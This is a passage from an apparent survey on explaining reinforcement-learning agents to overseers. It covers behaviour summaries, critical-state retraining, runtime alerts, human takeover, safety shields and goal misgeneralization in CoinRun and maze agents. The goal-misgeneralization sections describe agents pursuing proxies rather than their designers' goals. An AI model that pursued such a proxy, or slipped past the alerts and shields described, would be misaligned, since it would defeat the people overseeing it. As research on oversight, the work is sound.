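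Even for the other agents, the measure gives a larger distance when participants disagree with each other. For example, if the average rating is exactly right but the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the game results have one of 0.1, H is 0.41. The distances for the optimized agent's level ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, so some of them may reflect disagreement rather than a wrong average.

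It would be better to test whether participants can identify what would improve the agent. Researchers could ask them to choose among several changes, such as a smaller penalty for drowning or a shorter range of vision, then retrain the agent with each change and see which helps most. The study also had no group that watched randomly chosen clips, so its results show how the kinds of summary compare with each other, but not whether any of them is better than ordinary footage.

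### Choosing the better agent

The strongest evidence for behaviour summaries comes from studies in which people choose between agents. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three agents to play Pac-Man. One received the normal rewards, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

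The 133 participants were divided into four groups, all of which watched summaries made of five clips. For two groups, the clips were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied moments in which the agent's choice of action matters. For the other two, the clips were chosen at random from the games. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the video. Participants compared the agents two at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the agent that scored more points. In a separate task, they selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining a point for each correct object and losing one for each wrong object.

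| Clips | Chose the better agent | Points for identifying objects | Satisfaction with the videos in the object task (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Important moments, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Without saliency maps, people who saw important moments made significantly better choices than those who saw random clips. The random-clip group may have done no better than chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their 54% score runs from 45% to 64%. Important moments also helped people identify the objects, with or without the maps.

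Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered much of the screen, when it had not yet learned what to attend to. Participants with advanced experience of AI seemed to benefit more from the maps, but only 17 of them did the comparison task.

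Amir and Amir obtained similar results in 2018 with agents of low, medium and high quality. Huber and colleagues report that in two experiments, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips chose the better agent significantly more often than people who watched clips selected by simpler methods. The more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped further, especially when two agents were close in quality.

These results show that the choice of clips matters, but an overseer with a simulator can usually find the higher-scoring agent by comparing average scores. Summaries would be more useful where the score is incomplete or wrong. A study that defines the better agent as the one with the higher score does not test that case.

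A related problem is deciding whether to keep the new version of an agent after changing it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected the actions of an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid world. After each of five rounds, a program offered a different policy that agreed better with the corrections. Some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback, some on a random board, and some on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice that the agent had changed.

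Seeing the boards with the largest difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed the agent, and made them less likely to assume that feedback always helps. But finding such a board requires calculating both policies' scores on many boards, which would already show which policy is better on average. A single board can also mislead. If an update gains 10 points on one of 18 boards and loses one point on each of the others, the board with the largest difference shows an improvement, although the update loses 7 points overall. Overseers should therefore see the average score as well.

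### Predicting what an agent will do

Evidence on whether explanations help people predict behaviour is mixed. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams of robots in which each robot acts on its own limited view. It compares summaries that show which robots complete each task and which tasks must come before others with separate graphs for each robot, adapted from a method for single agents.

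In one study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. They had to say, for example, whether one task must always be completed before another. The new summaries came with a table of each robot's tasks and a list of ordering rules, so people could look up some answers directly. This makes the summaries useful, but the scores don't show that people could predict what the team would do in a new situation.

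A second study, with 21 participants, came closer to testing prediction. It used written answers to questions such as when a group of robots performs a task or why it doesn't. The new method separates conditions that must hold from those that may be needed, while the comparison method lists only those that must hold. Participants made significantly more correct predictions with the new method for every type of question. But the comparison method ignores cooperation between robots, so it was a weak comparison for questions about a team.

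Teaching people a policy is harder. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, in which students explain and correct a wrong solution. Participants watched a simulated robot in two tasks and then predicted its route in new situations. During the lessons, one group only made predictions, a second also explained them, and a third explained and corrected a mistaken route before predicting. A mistaken route might, for example, take a delivery robot on a shortcut through mud when a longer route would earn a higher total reward.

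The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, either immediately or a day or so later. The thesis nevertheless concludes that explaining and correcting mistakes improves retention, because those two groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse. These differences were not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct routes). The study does not provide evidence of a moderate benefit, but it could easily have missed one, since it had 39 participants and only 30 returned for the second test.

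Participants who explained their predictions mainly in terms of the robot's rewards and costs tended to predict its route better than those who imitated earlier examples. This suggests that knowing what the agent is optimising may help. But Narayan did not assign people to these ways of reasoning, so people who were better at the task may have preferred to think about rewards.

Identifying an agent's goal is also difficult. Towers and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to each pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

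| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The video worked best, which supports showing people what an agent does over time. Even so, participants often confused goals that lead to similar behaviour, such as eating dots and eating energy pills. The description of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. For every goal, the most common answer after seeing a saliency map was wrong, so the maps may have misled people.

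People can also see goals that an agent does not have. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to describe an agent while it learned to cross a frozen lake. One thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards didn't include safety. Others described it as memorising dangerous squares or considering which row to try next, but it used ordinary Q-learning with a table of values and did no such planning.

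The experiment partly encouraged these descriptions, because the agent looked like an elf and one question asked what was happening in its brain. In a second study, with 34 participants, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with service robots and again found that people's inferences fell into four groups (goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning). An overseer watching the fear-water agent could easily make the same kind of mistake and conclude that it is waiting for a safer log, when it simply assigns a lower value to jumping than to staying put.

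### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing what they have understood. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood an explanation and how often they identified the right goal. Participants said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of those were correct, compared with 35% of all answers. When the explanation was a description of the next action, only 21% of the answers they were very confident in were correct.

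People are sometimes more satisfied with the explanations that help them answer more accurately. In the Pac-Man study, people who saw important moments were more satisfied with the videos in the object task and scored higher. In the first study of robot teams, the new summaries led to better answers, but only one of seven ratings, for completeness, was significantly higher. In the second, all seven ratings were higher. Boggess and colleagues told participants in the summary study how many questions they had answered correctly before asking for their ratings, so those ratings may partly reflect participants' satisfaction with their own results.

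People may also prefer explanations that agree with what they already believe. In pilot tests for Narayan's study, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed their beliefs. An overseer with a wrong belief about an agent would need an explanation that contradicts that belief, and might dislike the explanation.

*ReShap* (2026) tests its interpretable policies by asking people to watch clips of two agents and rate their trust in each agent's decisions from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 is dangerous if the agent is unreliable, so the ratings have to be compared with the agents' performance. Huang and colleagues did make that comparison in 2018, using two policies for the video game Pong, one of which had trained for much longer. Sequeira and Gervasio report that seeing the policies' critical states helped people trust each policy to an appropriate degree.

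Decisions with consequences are better evidence of trust than ratings are. At the end of the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, participants chose whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play it, and their bonus depended on the score. To judge whether someone chose correctly, researchers also need to know how well that person plays, because handing the game to a mediocre agent is sensible only for someone who plays worse than the agent.

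## How are the explanations used to retrain or control an agent?

An overseer who has judged an agent correctly still has to decide whether to change its reward, improve its sensors, train it more in some states, or limit where it may operate. Some researchers have automated the retraining. Others use the measurements while the agent is operating, to warn a person or override the agent.

### Repairing the Frogger agents

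The fear-water agent never learned to value the lilypads, and the obvious repair is a smaller penalty for drowning. For the high-vision agent, the obvious repair is a shorter range of vision. Sequeira and Gervasio believe that their interestingness elements can indicate such adjustments, but they did not test this by repairing an agent and checking whether it improved.

Sequeira and Gervasio's results include a test of one repair. The optimized agent differs from the high-vision agent only in its range of vision, so retraining the high-vision agent with the shorter range should raise its mean level from 2.0 to about 4.6. But they knew this repair in advance because they had built in the flaw. An overseer who knew only that the agent waits too long on the road might instead increase the penalty for each time-step, which could make the agent cross carelessly.

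The right repair can also fail if the agent doesn't gather the experience it needs. Suppose an overseer lowers the fear-water agent's penalty and continues training at the low temperature used in the tests. Q-learning changes the value of a hop only when the agent makes that hop. This agent never hops towards the river, so its table would keep the old value for that hop. Starting it on a log could help it discover the lilypads, but wouldn't correct the value of the first hop from the grass. The overseer would have to start the agent in front of a log and also make it explore.

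If retraining is too expensive, limiting the agent's use may be enough. For example, if most of the optimized agent's recorded deaths occur at the higher levels, an overseer could restrict it to the lower ones.

### Finding the steps that matter

To choose states for retraining automatically, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to interfere with the agent. At each step, the mask either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. It learns to do this without changing the agent's total reward, so it minimises

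|η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where η is the expected total reward, π is the agent's policy and π̄ is the policy with the mask's interference. The steps at which the mask leaves the agent alone are the critical ones.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this objective by assuming that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own. Replacing actions can then only lower the average reward, so the mask can be trained to maximise the reward of the partly randomised agent. The mask could do this by never replacing an action, so *RICE* adds a bonus α for each one it replaces.

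A fully trained mask would therefore replace an action whenever this costs less than α in expected reward. A step is critical if

(value of the agent's action) − (average value of a random action) > α,

which is close to the definition of a critical state by Huang and colleagues. The mask learns this difference from rewards alone, so the method also works for agents without Q-values.

The assumption fails where the agent makes its worst mistakes. If a frog's four possible hops are worth 0, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 points and the agent takes the first, a random hop would earn 750 more points on average. The simplified mask would replace the action and rate the step as unimportant, although the agent needs correction there. The original objective avoids this problem in principle, because an improvement also changes the total reward.

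To check the selected steps, Cheng and colleagues randomise the agent's actions in the part of a run that the mask rates as most important. The fidelity score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the resulting change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of that part and L the length of the run. If randomising 10% of a run causes half the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. The simplified mask had similar fidelity to the original and took 16.8% less time to train on average.

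### Restarting from critical states

RICE then retrains the agent from a mixture of starting states. With probability p, it runs the old policy, finds the most critical state in that run and starts there. Otherwise it uses a normal start. It trains the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that changes a policy in small steps.

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One network with fixed random weights converts each state into a set of numbers, and another learns to predict them. The bonus is the squared prediction error multiplied by a coefficient λ. The error is large for new kinds of states and shrinks as the agent revisits them.

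Cheng and colleagues give a guarantee about the gap between the refined policy and the best possible one. Up to a constant factor, the gap is at most

ε / (1 − γ)² × max d\*(s) / d̂(s).

Here ε limits how much the refined policy could still gain on average by choosing a better single action. The last part compares how often two policies visit each state, where d\*(s) is the share of visits under the best policy and d̂(s) is the share under an improved policy that the selected states are supposed to represent. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a largest ratio of 10, the limit is 1,000 points times the constant, so the guarantee can be very loose.

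The guarantee also requires the old policy to visit every state that the best policy visits. The trained fear-water agent never goes near the lilypads, so the ratio for those states is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that RICE works poorly when the old policy visits too few states, because then only the exploration bonus can help.

To argue that critical states are better starts than random ones, they assume that a policy with a higher reward always has a smaller maximum ratio. They check this in a two-state example, but it isn't true in general. Under the fear-water agent's rewards, a frog that waits on the grass scores better than one that often drowns beside the lilypads, yet it visits fewer of the states on the best route. Even if the assumption holds, starting from critical states only lowers the upper limit on the gap, which does not prove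 that the gap itself is smaller.

### Does the explanation cause the improvement?

The experiments provide better evidence. Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applications: cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving, and altering malware to evade a detector. They compared it with ordinary further training using PPO and with a version of RICE that restarts from randomly chosen visited states. That version keeps the mixed starts and the exploration bonus, so comparing it with RICE isolates the effect of how RICE chooses states.

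| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states | Share of RICE's gain achieved with random states (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 33% |
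| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 | worse than before |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 21% |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |

RICE with critical states did best on every task. On the four robots, random states achieved 86% to 94% of the gain and ordinary further training achieved 76% to 95%, so the explanation contributed little there. In the applications, most of the gain disappeared with random states. The difference between critical and random states was large compared with the variation between results in driving and network defence, but only about one standard deviation for malware.

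Varying the starting states alone was not enough. With random states, RICE did worse than ordinary further training on five of the eight tasks. Restarting only from critical states, as *StateMask* does, was also unreliable and left the driving and network-defence agents worse than before. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the agent learns to handle those starts at the expense of others. Mixtures with p = 0.25 or 0.5 worked best, and removing the exploration bonus noticeably reduced performance.

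The comparison with random states does not rule out that critical states work because of when they tend to occur in a run, such as shortly before a failure. Any state from that point might work as well. Choosing random states from the same time-steps as the critical ones would test this.

The learning algorithm can also account for part of a gain in performance. Cheng and colleagues trained another Hopper agent with soft actor-critic. More training with that algorithm brought little progress, but switching to PPO let the agent improve further. A fair test of an explanation should therefore use the same algorithm, amount of training and exploration in every condition.

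*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) did control for the amount of exploration. It measured how much a state's Q-values differ between actions and treated the top 10% of states as critical. In those states, the agent took the action with the highest Q-value 95% of the time, so more of its exploration happened in other states. In a maze with a single gap between cliffs, this reduced the median time to learn the shortest path from 22,815 steps to 6,450. The comparison method explored about as much overall but spread its exploration over all states, so the benefit came from where the agent explored.

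Karino and colleagues make the agent explore less in critical states, while RICE makes it start exploring from them. The better choice probably depends on whether the agent already acts correctly in those states. For example, a frog that can cross a gap safely should cross it and explore beyond, but one that keeps making the same mistake needs to try something else. Cheng and colleagues point out that a critical state is of little use for retraining if the agent has already learned the best action there. They suggest filtering the states by measures such as prediction error, which an overseer could get from the interaction data.

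### Letting a language model choose the states

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) replaces the mask with a language model, GPT-4o. Its method, ULTRA, converts recorded runs into text and prompts the model to identify critical states, suggest what the agent should have done in them, and rate the agent's actions. During retraining, the agent can take the suggested actions, receive additional rewards from the model, or both.

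Using both gave the highest scores on all four tasks. In the table-tennis game Pong, the average return was 0.8, compared with 0.3 for both RICE and PPO. It was 3,987 against RICE's 3,756 for Hopper, 4,206 against 3,722 for Walker2d, and 6,250 against 5,932 for a simulated four-legged robot.

These comparisons change several things at once. Two further versions, tested in Pong and Hopper, help to separate the choice of states from the additional reward. The Hopper results are:

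| Who chose the critical states | Exploration bonus | Rewards from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 3,756 | 3,802 |
| Language model | 3,789 | 3,891 |

When the language model already supplied the rewards, letting it also choose the states raised the score by 89 points, a modest improvement given standard deviations of about 70. In Pong, the same change raised the return from 0.4 to 0.5. The language model's choice of states seems to have been somewhat better than the mask's, but the larger gain over RICE also depended on the language model's rewards and suggested actions. Tan and colleagues did not report a version with random states, so their results do not show how much either way of choosing states improved on random choice.

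The language model also had information that the mask lacked. For Pong, its instructions described how to catch the ball and told it to treat states as critical if a wrong action was likely to end the rally. A person had therefore already supplied part of the explanation, which may be sensible but makes the comparison with RICE less fair.

The published algorithm stores the suggested actions in a table and uses them when the agent meets the same state again. In Hopper, an exact match would almost never happen, so the method must have some way of matching similar states. If the matching is too loose, the agent will take actions suggested for a different situation. An overseer should record how often the agent takes a suggested action and whether the outcome improves when it does.

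### Alerts during operation

After training, measurements can also trigger the requests for help that Sequeira and Gervasio propose. For agents with neural networks, the program could send an alert when the confidence or familiarity score falls below a threshold. The threshold needs testing because situations are usually harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alerts.

Suppose the agent is about to make a serious mistake at 1% of steps. An alert detects 90% of these (the hit rate) and also goes off at 5% of the harmless steps (the false-alarm rate). Over 10,000 steps, this gives:

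| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistake coming | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are genuine. In general, the share is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate of mistakes, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. At the speed of the Frogger clips, about four steps per second, the person would get an alert every four seconds on average. Few people would keep taking these alerts seriously.

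A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more mistakes. If the hit rate fell to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, about 55% of alerts would be genuine, but the person would get no warning of 40 of the 100 mistakes. The better threshold depends on how many points are lost through a missed mistake and through an unnecessary takeover. If taking over always prevents a loss of 200 points, responding to an alert with a 15% chance of being genuine saves about 30 points on average, so it is worthwhile only if each takeover loses fewer points than that.

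Neither kind of alert would be likely to reveal the fear-water agent's fault. In its test games, it avoids the river with almost complete certainty, and the grass strip is familiar to it because it spends so much time there, so its confidence and familiarity would both be high. By contrast, the Hopper agent had a mean confidence of −0.8, so an alert for confidence below zero would go off most of the time even though that agent performs consistently well. An overseer should therefore test alerts against recorded failures. They should also measure how long before a failure the alert arrives, because in Frogger a warning one step ahead would give a person only a quarter of a second to respond.

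### When a person can take over

A person could learn beforehand where the agent needs help, instead of relying on alerts. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, describe a setting where a person can take control at any step for h steps, at a cost c. An ideal overseer would take over when the expected gain in future reward exceeds c. If the expected future reward is 100 points with the agent in control and 115 if the person takes over for the next h steps, the gain is 15, so taking over is worthwhile if c is 10 but not if c is 20. The person has to estimate this gain without knowing the agent's policy exactly.

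Menkes and colleagues choose a summary of complete runs to show the person in advance. To score a possible summary, they train a model on only its runs to predict the agent's actions, then test the model on other runs. The score is the average log probability that the model gives to the agent's actual actions. A genetic algorithm searches for the set of runs with the highest score.

One study used a simulated car on a four-lane road. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants watched a summary of five runs with either a high or a low score. They then answered ten questions, each showing two paused scenes, and chose the scene in which they would take over. The analysis used only the five questions that had a correct answer. People who saw the high-scoring summary did significantly better (p = 0.02).

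This suggests that the choice of runs can help people recognise where an agent needs help. But participants had to choose one of the two scenes to take over in, so the study could not measure how often they would intervene unnecessarily. They never took control of a moving car or experienced the drawbacks of doing so. The study also used a low-scoring summary as the comparison, so the benefit over randomly chosen runs is unknown.

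Menkes and colleagues point out that a summary can reproduce a policy well by showing common situations where mistakes hardly matter. The score they tested has this weakness because it gives every recorded action equal weight. A score that gave more weight to situations where a takeover would help should suit this task better. An overseer who had found this car's fault could also just keep the car out of the leftmost lane.

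### Explaining risk and overriding unsafe actions

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, AAMAS 2025) uses one network to estimate an action's future reward and another to estimate its risk. Risk is the expected discounted total of safety violations, such as hitting a wall. A policy graph shows both estimates for each group of similar states.

Developers can also use the risk estimate to control the agent. If the risk of the agent's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a "shield" replaces the action with one from a separate safety policy. After adding a shield, the developers can draw a new graph that labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision.

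A user study with 270 participants compared the estimates alone, the graph alone, and both together. It paired each with three ways of making the agent safer, giving nine conditions of 30 people. Participants watched the agent in a navigation task, with and without protection from an attack that altered its actions. They predicted its next action in a risky state, explained that action and judged whether it would reach its goal safely. They also picked the safer of two agents.

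| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Picked the safer agent (mean, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but it did no better than the graph alone for the unprotected agents and slightly worse at picking the safer agent. The figure of 73.7% is also uncertain, because the paper's separate results for the graph with the three protected agents (80%, 40.2% and 73.3%) average 64.5%. If those results are correct, the graph alone did worse than the estimates alone for protected agents.

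Participants also watched videos of an unprotected agent failing under attack and a protected one succeeding, so they could have picked the safer agent without understanding the explanations. A group that saw only the videos would show how much the explanations added.

The graphs were not very accurate. They predicted the original agent's action correctly 63.4% of the time when nothing interfered with it, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the protected agents. According to the paper's introduction, the risk estimates had an error of less than 33.5%, but in the detailed results this is true for only one of five agents. For the other four, the error was between 43% and 63%.

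To test the shield, Shefin and colleagues attacked the agents in states that the graph showed as risky. At an attack rate of 50%, this reduced the unprotected agent's safety by about 72%. A safety policy from an earlier method, AdvExRL, gave the best protection. But AdvExRL trains this policy to act as differently as possible from an adversarial policy, and the attack used an adversarial policy from the same method. The shield and the attack also relied on the same risk estimates. If these estimates miss a dangerous state, the attack will not test it and the shield will not protect the agent there. A fairer test would use failures found by an independent search.

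## What can simulated behaviour not show about a policy?

Of the 200 hops towards a log described earlier, 190 landed. If the hops were independent, the true landing rate in those conditions is probably between 91% and 97%. Records can establish what the agent did in the sampled situations and what followed, within sampling error. Predicting what it would do in other situations, or identifying what it was responding to, requires further evidence.

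### Policies and goals that leave the same records

The optimized Frogger agent met 348 of the 1,296 conceivable observations. Any table of actions that matches the agent's on those 348 would produce the same test games, whatever its other 948 entries contain. With four possible actions per entry, there are 4⁹⁴⁸ such tables, a number with 571 digits. If only 750 of the observations can occur, 402 entries are still undetermined, and the number of tables that differ on them has 243 digits.

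An overseer who has the policy itself can look up what it would do in an unvisited state. If the policy is a table, this may not help, because an entry the agent never used still holds its starting values, so all four hops tie. A neural network gives an output for any input, so the overseer can give it a new situation and read off the action. This shows what the policy would do only in situations that someone thinks to test.

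Goals are harder to identify than actions. A standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On these levels, "go right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same actions, so visit counts, action counts and rewards would also be the same. More runs of the same levels could not show which of the two goals the agent had learned.

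Moving the coin does separate them. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

Working out an agent's goal from simulated behaviour is similar to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. The ambiguity in CoinRun matters because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level require different actions when the coin is not at the end.

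A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a policy that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, although the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

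Armstrong and colleagues then used a proprietary algorithm to propose two possible goals from images of the new levels. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the correct goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, although some of the gain may come from the extra practice. Asking a person resolves the ambiguity only if the algorithm proposes the intended goal.

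Even "go right" was only one interpretation of the original agent's behaviour, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's value function suggested a different goal. Its values were highest just before the wall, and inspecting the network showed that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. This is a problem for anyone who identifies an agent's goals from local maxima in its value function. A Q-learning agent's choices follow from its values, but Langosco and colleagues used PPO, which learns the policy and the value function separately, so the two can diverge. Only the test with the permeable wall showed where the policy would go.

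### How much variety is enough?

An overseer who already suspects that the agent ignores the coin can easily test this by moving it. An overseer without that suspicion can vary the starting conditions more widely, hoping that the possible goals lead to different behaviour in some of them. Developers can also vary the conditions more widely in training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze needed more variety, and still relied on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

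*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may learn the wrong goal even when a few training levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for finding cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at least 0.99 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may stop at this policy. The same can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best score. In experiments with randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of three tasks until such levels made up about 10% of training. In the third task, about 1% was enough.

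Likewise in testing, if 1% of runs distinguish between the goals, pursuing the wrong one lowers the average score by at most 0.01. An overseer would notice the fault only by looking at those runs separately.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to find separating levels without knowing the wrong goal in advance. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method selects more of those levels for training. When 1% of the available levels had the cheese away from the corner, every version of the method taught the mouse to find it, while random selection did not.

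Regret could also help an overseer choose test situations, but this requires a good estimate of the best possible score. In a task with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than random selection. That version used the agent's highest past score on a level as the best possible score, and the agent rarely happened to do well on the levels that mattered. The method also fails if the program that generates levels never moves the cheese, unless the method can edit levels to move it.

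An agent's behaviour in new situations also depends on its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, training most of them on one object and then on a second. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects of a pair in new mazes and counting how often each agent reached one before the other.

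Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing one object over another, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents also still favoured features of the first object after training on the second. Two agents can therefore do equally well on their latest task and still make different choices elsewhere, and test records from that task would not show why.

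In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young could predict agents' choices from their training history with a small statistical model. They fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it also worked for agents trained in two. But they tested it on one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

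### Correlation and cause

In CoinRun, the coin's position coincided with the end of the level. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, study this kind of coincidence more generally. They put trained agents in small grid worlds, changed one thing at a time and compared the results with ordinary runs. They asked six questions:

| Question | Why ordinary runs were ambiguous | Manipulation | Result |
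|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent respond to the reward or the floor? | The reward's side always matched the type of floor | Move the reward or change the floor | One agent found the moved reward about half the time, the other 99.6% of the time |
| Does it remember a cue? | It could stay near one wall as a reminder | Push it to the opposite wall | With internal memory, it still chose correctly 99.6% of the time; without, at most 10.7% |
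| Can it find a reward anywhere in the room? | All test rewards were in the south | Move the reward | One agent succeeded at least 98.5% of the time everywhere, the other only 23% in the north |
| What would it have done if the other gate had been open? | A single run has only one open gate | Infer the answer from similar agents, without rerunning this one | It would have picked the same colour of reward, with a probability of 99.2% |
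| Which of two agents is the leader? | They move at the same time | Force the red agent to move | The probability that blue leads is 36% if blue moves the same way and 82% if it does not |
| Does the state of a door determine whether the agent fetches a key? | Both agents nearly always got the reward | Set the door and the key separately | One agent fetched the key 99.8% of the time with the door closed and 51.3% with it open; the other almost always fetched it |

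The first experiment used a corridor that ends in a left and a right branch. For one agent's training, a reward on the left always came with a sandy floor and a reward on the right with grass. In ordinary runs, this agent turned left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. To find out whether the reward's position caused the turn, one needs

P(left | do(reward left)) = Σ P(left | floor, reward left) × P(floor),

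where the sum runs over the two types of floor, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the position instead of just observing it. The ordinary records contain no runs with grass and a reward on the left, so one of the two terms has no data. Experiments can supply it. An agent that follows only the floor would turn left nearly always on sand and almost never on grass. With each floor half the time, the result would be about 50%. The measured figure was 53.6%.

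The correlation between an agent's behaviour and its success can be misleading. In an experiment by Déletang and colleagues, one agent got the reward in about 97% of the runs in which it fetched a key and 99% of those in which it did not, which suggests that the key was useless. When the researchers prevented it from having the key, however, it succeeded only about half the time. The agent normally skipped the key only when the door was already open, so ordinary runs hardly ever showed what happens when the door is closed and the agent has no key.

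One manipulation may not settle a question. In the experiment with two agents, the follower copies the leader about 90% of the time, while a leader would match a forced move by chance half the time. If the experimenter forces five of the red agent's moves and the blue agent matches all five, the probability that blue leads falls from 50% to about 5%.

Observing enough runs with independently chosen floors and reward positions would answer the questions about the floor and the room, so Déletang and colleagues' claim that observation alone could not answer any of their six questions is too strong. Wider starting conditions are sufficient when the possible cause is fixed before the run begins. The questions about the wall and the key require someone to intervene during the run, because the agent's own earlier actions determine where it walks and what it carries.

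The experimenter also has to think of the right cause to test. The floor is easy to notice in a small grid, but Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis can take a lot of work and that it is unclear how to automate this. Saulières reports that the field still has relatively few methods for finding what change to a state would alter an agent's action.

### Rules and SHAP values learned from traces

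Explanations that a program learns from traces have the same problem. For the agent that follows the floor, "turn left if the reward is on the left" and "turn left if the floor is sand" are equally short and fit the ordinary runs equally well, so a rule-learning program has no basis for selecting the correct one.

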